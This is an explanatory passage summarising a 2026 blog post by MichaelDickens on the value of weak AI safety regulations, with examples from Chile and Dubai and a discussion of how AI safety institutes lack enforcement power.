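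The blogger MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, supports weak rules but warns that politicians may treat them as a reason not to pass stronger ones. He adds that campaigners have limited time and might use it better by pushing for stronger rules. He wants a global ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, and doubts that weak rules alone can do much to prevent extinction.

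He argues that they prepare governments to do more. Officials who monitor developers learn who can build advanced models. Published safety tests and whistleblower protections make the public more likely to hear about dangerous behaviour. Whether weak laws lead to strong ones is uncertain. MichaelDickens found examples for and against. The best research he could find was a 1983 review of psychology experiments, which had mixed results on whether small requests make people more likely to accept larger ones.

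Some weak rules have changed behaviour or gained force later. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that companies there at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but that chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. In 2023 Dubai's international financial centre banned certain uses of AI unless they met conditions that included certification. It later created the certification scheme the ban needed.

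Similar additions could strengthen AI safety institutes, which outside the EU have no power to act on what they find. A government could refuse to buy any model that failed one of its institute's tests, without first having to take a foreign developer to court.
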